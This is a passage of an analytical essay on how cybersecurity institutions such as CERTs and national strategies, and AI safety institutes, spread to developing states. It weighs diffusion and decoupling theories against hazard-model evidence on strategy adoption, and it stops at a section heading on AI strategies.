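# How AI governance institutions spread to developing states, and whether capacity follows

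## The institutions that are spreading and what capacity means

Governments manage the risks of computing partly through a few standard institutions that rich states devised and other states later adopted. A computer emergency response team (CERT) receives reports of cyberattacks and coordinates the response. A national cybersecurity strategy is a government-wide document that sets cybersecurity aims and assigns responsibility for them. An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that tests AI models and advises on their risks. Many developing states now have a strategy or a CERT, and a few have started setting up AI safety institutes.

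A minister can create any of these institutions with a signature, but an institution also needs capacity, which is the ability to do its task. Capacity depends on staff, money, tools, access and authority.

### The Morris worm and the first CERT

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, most of them in research. A program that spreads between machines without users' help is called a worm, and this one became known as the Morris worm. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, identified four ways it spread. It used a debugging feature of sendmail, the program that routed electronic mail, to send its code to a distant machine and start it there. It exploited a flaw in fingerd, a program that gave out users' names and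 telephone extensions. It guessed passwords. Once inside a machine, it also used "trusted host" settings, which let users of one computer on a local network access others without a password. The worm destroyed no files, but its copies accumulated until machines became extremely slow.

NIST's *Incident Response*, guidance from the US standards agency, divides incident handling into detection, response and recovery, with preparation as broader, ongoing work. The handling of the worm went through all three stages, but almost nobody had prepared.

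The first reports came in from several sites at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and by early morning the worm was in thousands of machines. People who noticed it did not know whom to tell, or how. Many of the staff ran the computers part-time, alongside their own research, and some could not tell that a worm had hit them. Sites pulled their machines off the network, often leaving one or two connected to study the program and talk to other sites. Disconnecting stopped the infection but also cut sites off from news of repairs, so they fell back on telephone and fax. During Thursday researchers identified the flaws in sendmail and fingerd, and by late that night a group at the University of California, Berkeley, whose version of the UNIX operating system the worm had attacked, had posted repairs for both. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice about the repairs and had no UNIX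 expert on site to judge between them. Most sites were clean by Friday evening, but some had reportedly still not reconnected almost a month later.

A CERT provides what was missing during those two days. It gives victims one known place to report to, compares their reports, and finds people who can work out what the attack does. It also warns others the attack has not yet reached and distributes a fix that a competent person has checked. The victims' own technicians usually make the repairs, and the CERT follows up until their systems are running again.

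The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon research agency that had founded the Internet's forerunner, set up the first such team within weeks. Its coordination centre, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, had five staff and could call on more than 100 specialists. When DARPA (1988) announced the team that December, it explained that no single organisation could keep in-house experts on every kind of computer. From the start, the CERT was also meant to "serve as a prototype" for teams elsewhere. The US Department of Energy began its own in February 1989. According to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the growing number of teams struggled to work across languages, time zones and differing rules, and a second worm in October 1989 showed how badly they coordinated. The teams founded the forum in 1990 to improve coordination.

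National CERTs now offer a wider range of services. ITU's *Guide to Developing a National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2025), which the United Nations telecommunications agency wrote with the World Bank and dozens of other organisations, lists four core ones: responding to incidents, managing vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), tracking current threats, and sharing knowledge. Some national CERTs also run a security operations centre, which watches government networks for signs of attack. This requires different equipment from answering the telephone. Many teams call themselves CSIRTs (computer security incident response teams) or CIRTs (computer incident response teams), and ITU treats these names and CERT as interchangeable.

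### What a cybersecurity strategy contains

ITU acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of a national cybersecurity strategy. Its guide advises governments to set out a vision with priorities, state who is responsible for what, and describe the programmes that will follow. It names seven areas to cover: governance; critical infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications; risk management; incident response, including the national CERT; skills and public awareness; legislation; and international cooperation. The guide does not cover military cyber operations.

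The advice also covers process. A government names a lead authority, takes stock of its situation, plans the funding, drafts and approves the text, carries it out and evaluates the results. The 2025 edition puts more weight than the 2021 edition on dedicated budget lines, costs in later years and fully funded initiatives. A strategy that covers all seven areas but has no budget would still count towards ITU's figure of 136 countries with a strategy. Since many governments draft from the same guide, a well-organised table of contents is weak evidence of the state's capacity.

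### AI safety institutes and their network

The UK founded the first AI safety institute. In April 2023 it set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November, at the close of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the institute would test new models before and after their release for harms ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Its mission, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The United States created its own institute during the same summit, according to Cliffipedia's *AI Safety Institute*, a copy of the Wikipedia article.

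To test a model, an evaluator has to decide which danger the test is about, choose or build tasks that bear on it, and then try to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call capability elicitation. Without that last step, a weak result may only reflect poor instructions or missing tools. The evaluator also has to record the settings and scoring rules so that the result can be compared with another laboratory's. France's institute, writing for evaluators with few resources, said they run short of time, computing power, access and expertise, and advised them to settle first what decision a test will inform.

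At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network described its members as "technical organisations" but admitted "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, so a state could join without having founded an institute (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Cliffipedia's list of the states behind the Seoul plan includes Germany and Italy, which were not founding members of the network, and does not include Kenya, which was.

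A year later, the network dropped the word "safety" from its name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The membership stayed the same. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. By then they had completed their first joint guidance on how to run evaluations.

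### Advice and compulsion

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand documents, order a product off the market or fine a company that refuses. An AI safety institute, in the form the UK gave it, tests and advises. The developers who agreed at Bletchley to submit their models did so voluntarily and would have broken no rule by refusing. Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* reports Sunak saying that binding requirements would probably come later but that speed mattered more for now.

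The first CERT worked under the same limit. GAO noted that it had "no authority" and could only recommend, and its officials knew they would have to persuade others to listen. A cybersecurity strategy cannot compel anyone either. Compelling people requires binding law, meaning rules that create enforceable duties. A parliament can, for instance, oblige power companies to report attacks to the national CERT, which would otherwise have to ask for the reports. Guidance and bills that have not yet passed do not have this force.

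### Which states count as developing

Kenya is the only member of the AI network that aid agencies would call a developing state, meaning one on the OECD's list of aid recipients. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps the list so that donors count their aid in the same way. The list is based on the World Bank's income classes and covers low- and middle-income states outside the European Union, including both Chad and Brazil.

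Researchers often draw the line elsewhere, because their funder or their data determines which states they study. The World Bank aims the strategy guide especially at "low- and middle-income countries", which is close to the OECD's list. *Cyber Incident Management in Low-Income Countries*, by Hountomey, Bahsi and colleagues, covers a group that, under the World Bank's classification, is far smaller and excludes Kenya. The UK and Singapore limited their programme to strengthen national CERTs to Commonwealth members. The UK government's *Commonwealth nCSIRT Capacity Building Programme* (2021) therefore praises the documented procedures of Uganda, Vanuatu and Brunei in one sentence, although Brunei is a high-income oil producer that is not on the OECD's list. States also leave the list as they grow richer, as Chile and Uruguay did in 2018, so a study of twenty years of adoption has to decide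 whether to class a state by its income then or now. Two studies can disagree about "developing states" simply because they define the group differently.

### Existence, ability and outcomes

Assessing whether a state has gained capacity means asking whether its new institution exists, whether it can do its task, and whether it changes outcomes. Each question needs different evidence, but people often treat a good answer to one as an answer to another. Hountomey and colleagues make this point about international indices of national cybersecurity, whose lower levels record whether the building blocks exist more than whether they work.

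Take an invented CERT. A decree names it the national team, four people work there, and it has no tools for monitoring networks.

It certainly exists. In any count of states with a national CERT it adds exactly as much as a team of two hundred.

The team's ability is harder to judge. Assessors commonly use the SIM3 model, which scores a team from 0 to 4 on 44 points covering organisation, staff, tools and process. A 3 means that the head of the team has formally approved a written text, and the basic stage of the European Union's version requires a 3 on most of the organisational points. Our four people could meet many of those requirements with the decree and a few well-drafted pages. They would score 0 on monitoring tools and 1 on any procedure they know by heart but have never written down.

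The score matters less than how the office responds when somebody reports an attack. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for sick leave. The first reports of the Morris worm came in at nine in the evening, when this office would probably be shut. Without monitoring tools, it would learn of an attack only if a victim chose to report it. During working hours it could take that report, warn others and run a campaign on passwords, and the UK guide counts such modest services as real achievements for a poor state. Four staff is not a hopeless number, since the first CERT had five. That team relied on its list of specialists, and we cannot tell from a decree whether the invented CERT has anyone to call. The UK guide points small teams to free, open-source monitoring software, but somebody still has to install it and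 read its reports.

Outcomes are the hardest of all to attribute to an institution. Most sites got rid of the Morris worm in two days, before any CERT existed, largely thanks to university experts, so a quick recovery does not prove that a response team helped. A capable team can also fail through no fault of its own. Weeks after the worm, intruders entered machines at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation through a flaw that Berkeley had sent out a repair for in October. The supplier of Livermore's other computers had not issued a repair, and Mitre had missed a machine.

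Even the size of the damage is uncertain. Press accounts said the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a figure reportedly reached by assuming that a tenth of the machines at every site were infected, as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had estimated for its own. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infected computers and losses of $100,000 to $10 million. To assess the invented CERT, one would want to compare how long attacks went unnoticed and how quickly victims recovered before and after the decree. A team without monitoring tools cannot produce those numbers. If a donor bought it the tools, the national count of incidents would rise because the CERT had become better at detecting attacks.

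## Theories of why governments copy institutions

A government could have set up the hypothetical CERT with four staff and no monitoring tools for several reasons. Attacks on local banks may have alarmed the minister, a lender may have asked for a national CERT, or the minister may have noticed that every neighbouring state had one. Political scientists and sociologists have tried for decades to tell such motives apart. The motive affects what happens afterwards, since a government that wanted fewer attacks has more reason to pay for a CERT that can stop them.

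### Four mechanisms of diffusion

Diffusion occurs when adoption by some states changes the chance that others adopt. Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion*, a handbook chapter, reports a consensus that it results from interdependence, so it does not count as diffusion when two governments respond separately to the same problem. For example, the US Department of Energy set up its computer emergency response team (CERT) soon after DARPA set up its own, but both had just seen the same worm spread, so the dates alone are not enough to show whether DARPA's decision influenced the department's.

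In their *Introduction* to a set of articles on the spread of liberal economic and political policies, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) group the explanations into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. They reviewed the research on each in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007), where they call emulation "social construction".

In coercion, a stronger party changes the consequences of refusing to adopt an institution. It may attach conditions to a loan or to market access, and the 2007 review also counts subtler influence, such as an international organisation's near-monopoly on expert advice. In competition, no one makes a demand, but a government loses money if it does nothing while a rival for the same foreign investment adopts a rule that investors like. In learning, a government looks at results elsewhere and changes its mind about what works. Emulation does not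 depend on results. A government adopts an institution because leading states have it, because experts have a persuasive account of why modern states need it, or because states it regards as its peers have adopted it.

In the conclusion to their book on diffusion, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons report strong support for competition and emulation. They are doubtful about learning as economics textbooks describe it, because it requires more information and better inference than governments can manage. They argue that competition matters where investors can trace their returns directly to a policy, as with taxation, investor protections and rules on moving capital. Few investors could trace their returns to a CERT, so coercion and emulation are likelier mechanisms for cybersecurity institutions, although a foreign bank that keeps losing money to fraud may well care about the local CERT. AI law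 is closer to taxation because it can add directly to a company's costs.

### Pressures that make organisations alike

DiMaggio and Powell asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) why organisations in the same field end up so similar. They called this convergence isomorphism and attributed it to three pressures, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe in their survey of later research, *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (2017). Coercive pressure comes from the state or from another organisation that one depends on, such as a customer that buys only from certified suppliers. Mimetic pressure arises when an organisation is unsure what to do and imitates a peer that seems successful or influential. Normative pressure comes mostly from professions, whose members learn the same standards in training and carry them into the organisations that employ them.

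Coercive pressure is nearly the same as coercion, while emulation covers both mimetic and normative pressure. Combining those two hides a difference that could matter for CERTs. A technician who learns the profession's norms by working with other response teams may gain skills as well as a template, while a minister who imitates an admired state gains only the template.

The theory is well known but has been tested relatively little. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that only a few studies check whether organisations become more alike, while most assume it and study how a practice spread. The results also depend on the measure. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found a high degree of isomorphism among British public organisations when they measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less when they measured convergence on a common practice. In an older study of American schools, Meyer, Scott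 and Strang found more similarity at the higher levels of administration than at the lower ones, which are closer to the teaching. Cybersecurity could easily follow the same pattern, with strategies that share ITU's headings and CERTs that work in quite different ways.

### Decoupling

An organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, goals and written policies, can differ from its day-to-day work for years without the organisation collapsing. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explained how. It argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society regards them as the proper way to do things, whereas the usual theory held that organisations adopt them because these structures coordinate work well. Meyer and Rowan call such beliefs about what is proper myths. A myth in this sense can be true, but people accept it without checking whether it helps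 in the case at hand. A company that employs economists gains standing with investors even if nobody reads the analyses, and a No Smoking sign protects the owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it.

When the structure an organisation is expected to have gets in the way of its work, it can refuse to conform, but it then loses the support that conformity brings. It can cut itself off from outsiders, who then lose patience with it. It can admit that its structure does not fit its work, which destroys its standing, or promise reform, which concedes that the present structure is inadequate. Decoupling avoids these problems. The organisation keeps the structure, lets staff sort out the work informally, and discourages anyone from comparing the two. Its goals become vague and data on results disappear. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat but avoid information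 on cure rates. Accrediting agencies and governments often cooperate by taking credentials at face value, because relying on categories is more stable than inspecting.

A CERT is a good candidate for decoupling because outsiders cannot easily judge its output. Meyer and Rowan contrast a car, which customers and governments can inspect, with a high school graduate, who is harder to discredit through legal action. An attack that a CERT prevented is even harder to inspect. If decoupled bodies avoid evaluation, the lack of any published evaluation is weak evidence that a CERT is decoupled, since poor states also lack the money to evaluate.

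None of this requires deceit, though the literature is not quite consistent on this point. Boxenbaum and Jonsson call decoupling a conscious disconnect and write that close inspection would expose such organisations as frauds. Meyer and Rowan thought the confidence that staff display was "in no way fraudulent" and might be the best way to get real effort out of them. A gap between a strategy and a CERT's work does not show what a minister intended.

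### Isomorphic mimicry

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews 2012) brought these ideas to development aid. Its central term, isomorphic mimicry, means copying the outward form of a successful institution without acquiring its function. The paper starts from how slowly states gain capacity. On a World Bank index of government effectiveness, rescaled so that Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008. If it scored 1 at independence in 1948, it gained 1.5 points in sixty years. At that pace it would take another 300 years to reach Singapore's score. For the 15 weakest states, averaged over three indices, the figure is 672 years.

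These are not forecasts, because they assume steady progress on scales built from people's judgements. That assumption favours Myanmar, since a higher starting point would mean it had progressed more slowly. But they do show that a donor whose project ends in a few years is unlikely to see any honest measure of the state's ability change in that time.

A public body needs legitimacy to keep its budget, and it can earn that by doing its job well or by mimicry, which means pointing to a recognised model elsewhere. Doing the job well takes years and may fail, while the model is available at once and international experts will vouch for it as best practice. Donors also prefer the model because they must account for their spending, and a new law or a count of training sessions is much easier to show at the end of the year than a change in how officials behave. So the government passes the law,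 the donor reports a reform, and both go on to the next project. Inside the new body, managers find that nobody rewards results, so they stick to the rules, and front-line staff do the minimum.

In the Solomon Islands, which were recovering from violence in the early 2000s, an international assistance mission provided a modern courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

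Once the failure is visible, the obvious remedies tend to prolong it. The government can write a better policy, which the same weak body then fails to carry out, or it can train the staff. A donor can run its own project through a separate unit, which may work well but never spreads. Or governments and donors can put in more money, reasoning that the same structure works in Denmark. Pritchett and colleagues call the result a capability trap, and their Indian example shows that a programme can bring improvements without escaping it. Researchers found 48 per cent of rural teachers absent in the states they surveyed in 1996, and the government launched a national school programme in 2001. When the team returned in 2008, enrolment was higher and many buildings were better, but the preliminary figure for absence was still 48 per cent.

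A sincere reform can also fail because ministers or donors ask too much of a new body too early. Pritchett and colleagues call this premature load bearing. Suppose parliament requires every bank, hospital and power company to report cyberattacks to the four-person CERT within a day. Reports arrive faster than the staff can read them. Companies that get no answer stop reporting or submit empty forms. The staff spend their time on the backlog instead of learning to analyse attacks, and the politicians who backed the CERT stop defending it. If only banks had been required to report, the staff might have learned the job.

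The authors think copying is entirely appropriate where a problem has a universal technical solution, such as a cheap vaccine. They expect it to fail where officials must use their judgement in large numbers of dealings with people, as in schools and courts. A CERT does both kinds of work. The Berkeley repair for sendmail was useful wherever the flawed version ran, and any team could pass it on, but persuading an embarrassed bank to admit an intrusion depends on local trust, which a government can't copy from abroad. If they are right, a copied CERT should become fairly good at relaying warnings and fixes well before it becomes good at handling incidents.

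### Two tests: science policy and public budgets

Martha Finnemore's *International Organizations as Teachers of Norms* (1993) tested whether need explains why states founded science policy bodies, the offices or ministries that coordinate a state's scientific research. Few states had one in the mid-1950s, but over the next two decades states at every level of development founded them. If need were the cause, a state would found one once it had enough science to coordinate, reached a certain income, or faced a military threat that made research urgent. Finnemore compared founding dates with indicators of each condition, including numbers of scientists, research spending, income per head and defence spending. The indicators did not predict adoption. Some states acted when they had large scientific establishments and others when they had hardly any scientists.

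The activities of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, fitted the pattern much better. It had begun to promote the idea that states should direct science, and it helped governments set up the bodies. Finnemore concluded that UNESCO had "taught" states to want them. The 1960s also produced dozens of newly independent states, which were founding ministries of every sort and could have caused a cluster of adoptions anyway. Finnemore's account of UNESCO's dealings with particular governments answers part of that objection. The study covers the founding of the bodies but offers little on whether they later coordinated any research.

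Matt Andrews, who co-wrote *Looking Like a State*, studied what happens after adoption in *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?* (2010), which covers 31 countries. African governments had spent years revising budget laws and installing new accounting systems, often with donor support. Donors assess the results with a framework called PEFA (Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability), which grades each item from A to D. Some items concern whether a law or procedure exists and others whether officials follow it, so Andrews could compare the two. He found that governments prepared budgets better than they carried them out and that practice lagged behind laws and procedures. Reforms had also gone further where they involved a small group of officials than where they depended on many people across government.

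According to Pritchett and colleagues, Mozambique's public finance system scored higher than any in Africa except those of South Africa and Mauritius. It averaged a B on the items about form but a C on those about practice. Officials in the spending ministries said the new systems required management skills they did not have, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

The difference is only one grade, and it depends on someone's judgment about which items count as form. A more serious problem is that a single assessment cannot show whether practice is stuck or just behind. Mozambique's civil war had ended less than two decades earlier, and a C may have been the best its practice had ever been. The officials' complaint is better evidence of mimicry than the grades, because it explains why practice might not catch up. Andrews's finding about small groups also applies to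 cybersecurity. A few people can run a CERT, but a rule that every ministry must secure its own systems depends on thousands of people and should take much longer to have any effect.

### When the form comes first

A successful reform also has a gap between form and function halfway through. An observer assessing the early CERTs just after the second worm might have found much form but little function, yet the teams went on to found FIRST.

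Researchers who think form can lead to function point to cases where a formal commitment gave someone leverage. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite Edelman's 1992 study of American employment equity laws, which made organisations change their structures and then their practice, even though the organisations had considerable influence over what counted as compliance. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), found that governments often ratified human rights treaties as window dressing and that ratification did not by itself improve their conduct. But conduct did improve where citizens had stronger links to international civil society, whose activists could hold a government to its promises. A decree founding a CERT might similarly give the head of the team grounds to ask for a budget and give banks a reason to answer the team's calls.

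Change can also come from inside an organisation. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes how the leaders of a government agency in a post-communist country adopted a new budgeting method for show. To keep up appearances, they had to hire people who understood the method. The recruits believed in it, gained influence and eventually put it into practice. Meyer and Rowan had allowed for something like this, writing that people who commit themselves to an organisation's public face also commit themselves to making things work backstage. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective in the long run.

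Cost is another reason to copy. A poor state cannot try out ten ways of organising incident response, and if Garrett and colleagues are right that textbook learning is too demanding for governments, then copying a state that seems to manage well is a reasonable shortcut. Its value depends on how well the model works, though. CERTs have operated for decades, whereas AI safety institutes are so new that nobody has had long to observe their results. Pritchett and colleagues add that successful states do not all share one form. The Netherlands pays for pupils to attend schools of their choice and gets results at or slightly above the average for OECD countries, many of which run their schools through large central ministries.

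The two camps agree on more than it seems. In the cases about leverage, outside pressure came from employees who could sue and activists who could embarrass a government abroad. In the agency Tilcsik studied, the recruits stayed long enough to gain influence. Pritchett and colleagues also want outside pressure, and they favour Cash on Delivery aid, in which the donor pays for verified results and lets the government choose how to get them. The camps still disagree about how often a new body in a poor state has outsiders who can complain and insiders who stay. A company that gets no help from its national CERT may not know what help it was due, and trained analysts can leave for better pay.

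### What each theory predicts

Meyer and Rowan published eleven years before the first CERT was created, and most of the later work concerns schools, budgets or economic policy. The table applies these arguments to strategies, CERTs and AI institutions.

| Theory | Who adopts | How similar the texts are | Whether capacity later rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | States that depend on a lender, donor or trading partner that wants the institution | Close to the stronger party's template, at least in the parts it checks | Only while the stronger party checks the work as well as the text |
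| Competition | States whose rivals for investment have adopted | Alike in the provisions investors notice | Only if investors can tell a working body from a paper one |
| Learning | States that have the problem and can see results elsewhere; some decline after seeing poor results | Adapted to local conditions | Usually, since the government wanted the function |
| Emulation | States with close ties to international organisations and admired peers, whatever their need | Very similar | No link to adoption either way |
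| Decoupling | No distinct prediction | Similar, with varied practice behind them | The gap lasts, and evaluations are rare |
| Isomorphic mimicry | Weak states that rely on outside approval | Close to best practice and beyond the state's means | Flat, through repeated reforms |
| Form before function | As for emulation or coercion | Similar at first, diverging as staff revise them | Rises after a delay, faster where outsiders can press |

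Statistics on which states adopted an institution can help distinguish the four diffusion mechanisms, though not cleanly. Coercion and emulation would both produce near-identical texts, so shared wording proves neither, and the date of a loan or a consultant's visit would be more useful. Adoption statistics cannot distinguish isomorphic mimicry from form before function, because both predict a good document and a weak team for the first few years. Their predictions differ on what happens when a government revises its strategy and on what its CERT can do five or ten years after the decree. Many CERTs are now old enough for this comparison, but AI safety institutes are not.

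## Statistics on which states adopted and when

Testing these predictions requires adoption dates for enough states to show a pattern, and national cybersecurity strategies have existed long enough to provide them. *Role of International Organizations and Formal Alliances in the Global Diffusion* (Kostyuk and Sidorova, 2024) records when each of 160 states published its first general, government-wide strategy. Between 1999 and 2018, 97 states did so, 17 of them by the end of 2010 and the other 80 over the next eight years.

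Adoption sped up more than those counts suggest, because fewer and fewer states were left without a strategy. Roughly 1 per cent of the remaining states adopted one each year up to 2010, and roughly 10 per cent did each year after that.

### How a hazard model works

The hazard is the chance that a state adopts in a given year if it has not adopted already, so those two percentages are rough hazards. Kostyuk and Sidorova analysed their dates with the Cox proportional-hazards model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive:

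h(t|x) = h0(t) exp(βx)

Here h(t|x) is the hazard in year t for a state with characteristic x, such as its level of internet use. The baseline hazard, h0(t), is common to all states and can rise or fall from year to year. The coefficient β measures the effect of the characteristic. Raising x by one unit multiplies the hazard by exp(β), which is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 1 means the characteristic makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means each one-unit increase doubles the hazard.

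The researcher estimates β by comparing each adopter with the states that had not yet adopted at that date. Suppose four states have no strategy in 2014, and they are alike except that one has a characteristic with a hazard ratio of 1.26. If exactly one state adopts that year, the chance that it is the one with the characteristic is 1.26 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1.26), or 30 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if the characteristic made no difference. Software repeats this calculation for every adoption and finds the β that makes the real sequence most likely. The baseline hazard multiplies every term in the fraction, so it cancels out.

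Cancelling the baseline is convenient, but it leaves out most of the answer to Kostyuk and Sidorova's opening question, what explains the surge after 2010. Anything that pushed all states at once, such as news of alarming attacks abroad, goes into the baseline. The ratios help to explain why some states adopted before others, but not why so many adopted at all.

At the end of 2018, 63 of the 160 states still had no strategy, though some may have published one the following spring. Dropping these states would leave only the adopters, and recording them as never adopting would be false for any that adopted later. The Cox model treats them as censored, which means it counts each one among the states that could have adopted in every year up to 2018 and assumes nothing about what it did afterwards. The final data set has 2,470 observations, each covering one state in one year, and 94 adoptions,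 after a few were dropped because of missing data.

### What predicted adoption

The middle column of the table comes from models that each include one explanation, plus democracy and internet use. The right-hand column comes from a single model that includes all the explanations. The brackets show confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

| Characteristic | Hazard ratio, tested separately | Hazard ratio, full model |
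|---|---|---|
| Past cyberattacks on the state | 1.03 (0.93 to 1.15) | 1.07 (0.97 to 1.18) |
| Membership of international organisations | 1.33 (1.18 to 1.59) | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| Strategies adopted by allies | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.47) | 1.26 (1.06 to 1.51) |
| Strategies adopted by states with the same colonial past | 0.86 (0.73 to 1.00) | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |
| Strategies adopted by states with the same language | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11) |
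| Democracy | 1.67 to 1.99, depending on the model | 1.94 (1.20 to 3.12) |
| Internet users as a share of the population | 1.99 to 2.27, depending on the model | 1.95 (1.36 to 2.80) |

The ratio for democracy compares democracies with all other states. The other ratios give the change in hazard for each standard deviation, a measure of how far states typically lie from the average. A state whose allies' adoption is two standard deviations above average therefore has 1.26 × 1.26, or 1.59, times the hazard of an average state. If the average state has a 10 per cent chance of adopting each year, about the rate after 2010, it has a 41 per cent chance of adopting within five years, compared with 57 per cent for the state with the higher hazard.

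But few states are in that position. The median value for allies' adoption equals the minimum, so in at least half of the observations the state almost certainly had no adopting ally to follow. The highest value is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The estimate therefore depends mainly on a minority of heavily allied states, and we can infer little from it about a poor state with few alliances.

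Internet use predicts adoption more strongly than any of the diffusion variables. A state one standard deviation above the average in internet use has 3.8 times the adoption hazard of a state one standard deviation below it, while the same difference in allies' adoption multiplies the hazard by 1.59. The diffusion variables also add little to the model's concordance, the share of pairs of states in which the model gives the higher hazard to the one that adopted first. Guessing would score 0.5. The model with democracy, internet use and the cyberattack variable scores 0.69, and adding all the diffusion variables raises the score only to 0.714.

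The ratio for internet use may reflect need, since a state with more people online has more to protect. Finnemore, by contrast, found that no indicator of need predicted which states founded science policy bodies. But internet use and income per head are so closely correlated (83 per cent) that Kostyuk and Sidorova left income out of their main models, so the ratio may partly reflect the fact that richer states have more officials to write strategies. Spreading internet access would bring a developing state closer to a strategy if the ratio reflects need, but not necessarily if it reflects income.

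### Why cyberattacks seem not to matter

Kostyuk and Sidorova conclude that threats do not drive adoption, contrary to earlier studies. They measure threats by the number of large, publicly known campaigns with strategic aims that a state had suffered in all previous years. At least half of the observations have the lowest possible value on this measure.

That measure leaves out most of the attacks a developing state is likely to experience. A data set of strategic campaigns does not include a gang draining accounts at local banks or an intrusion that nobody noticed. A state without monitoring tools will have few known attacks, for the same reason that the invented CERT had few. A worldwide rise in attacks would not register either, because it is part of the baseline, which is the study's stated reason for leaving out any variable for global threats. The ratio of 1.03 is therefore decent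 evidence that being the target of a famous campaign did not make a state adopt sooner, but weak evidence about fear of attack in general, which could have produced much of the wave after 2010.

A different measure of threat, the strategies adopted by a state's adversaries, also showed no clear association with adoption (1.03, with a range of 0.90 to 1.18).

### Whether allies influence each other

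A hazard ratio above 1 for allies' adoption could reflect learning, coercion or emulation. Kostyuk and Sidorova write that nations "learn from their allies", but their data record only whether an ally had a strategy. Testing for learning would require a measure of whether the ally's strategy had worked. The data also have no variable for loans or aid, so they cannot be used to test for coercion by donors.

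A more basic problem, which the paper's appendix acknowledges, is that states tend to choose allies with similar interests and enemies. Two allies may therefore have reacted to the same events, as the first two American CERTs did, rather than influenced each other. The appendix cites a proof by Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas that observational data alone cannot separate influence from this kind of similarity unless the researcher makes strong assumptions. An experiment could, but military alliances cannot be assigned at random.

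The result for allies is also fragile. Adding a variable for NATO membership lowers the ratio to 1.17 (0.98 to 1.41), and adding the strategies of geographically close states lowers it to 1.19 (0.99 to 1.44). Both ranges include 1. Membership of international organisations holds up better, with a ratio of 1.30 (1.08 to 1.55) once the model includes distance. This may be the more relevant result for developing states, most of which belong to many organisations but not to NATO. But the variable covers far more than bodies that deal with cybersecurity. A government that belongs to a hundred organisations employs many diplomats and officials, and may publish more strategies of every sort.

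The Organization of American States (OAS) is the paper's main illustration of how an organisation can help. It wrote a regional cybersecurity strategy in 2004, sent teams to Colombia, Panama, and Trinidad and Tobago, and helped Jamaica's government draft its first strategy at a two-day event in Kingston in 2014. Yet in the appendix OAS members have a hazard ratio of 0.52 (0.28 to 0.93), so they adopted at about half the rate of comparable states. The help may still have been useful, because the OAS may have concentrated on slow governments, and the model separately accounts for the influence of allies, many of which are other OAS members. Membership is also a poor proxy for which governments received help and when.

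States that shared a colonial past with earlier adopters did not adopt faster either, and if anything were slower. A shared language made no difference. Shared history may still have influenced the content of what states adopted, which a model of adoption dates cannot detect. Russia's Doctrine of Information Security of 2000 treated harmful information, as well as insecure computers, as a threat to the state, and Kostyuk and Sidorova describe how Belarus, Ukraine and Uzbekistan copied this approach in their own laws and doctrines.

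The data also do not measure capacity, because a state is coded 1 in the year it publishes a strategy, whether or not anyone then carries it out. By 2018 only 28 of the 97 adopters had updated their strategies. This low number proves little, because most had adopted within the previous eight years and many would not yet have been due for a new edition. A study of those 28 would be valuable, because the theories of mimicry and of form before function make different predictions about what happens at revision.

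### What officials say about their reasons

Interviews can get closer to motives. For the thesis *The Emergence of Cyber Security as a National Security Policy Concern*, Kuus (2024) interviewed 14 experts and policymakers, some of whom had worked on first strategies, and read the strategies of Canada, Croatia and Lithuania. Kuus compared four possible causes (diffusion of policies and norms, economic considerations, crises, and technological change) and found that diffusion and technological change were the main ones. In these accounts, governments took up cybersecurity after other states or an international organisation had done so, and as new technology spread at home.

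This agrees well with the statistics, in which international ties and internet use predict adoption but past attacks do not. The agreement adds some support because the methods have different weaknesses. Officials may remember the reasons that reflect best on them, but few would volunteer that they had copied a neighbour, so their emphasis on diffusion is fairly credible. The choice of cases is a bigger limitation. All three states are NATO members, and all NATO members had a strategy by 2018, so Kuus could not compare them with an ally that had not adopted one. None of the three is a developing state today, and Lithuanian officials who followed NATO may have had staff ready to act on the strategy.

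### How many states have an AI strategy

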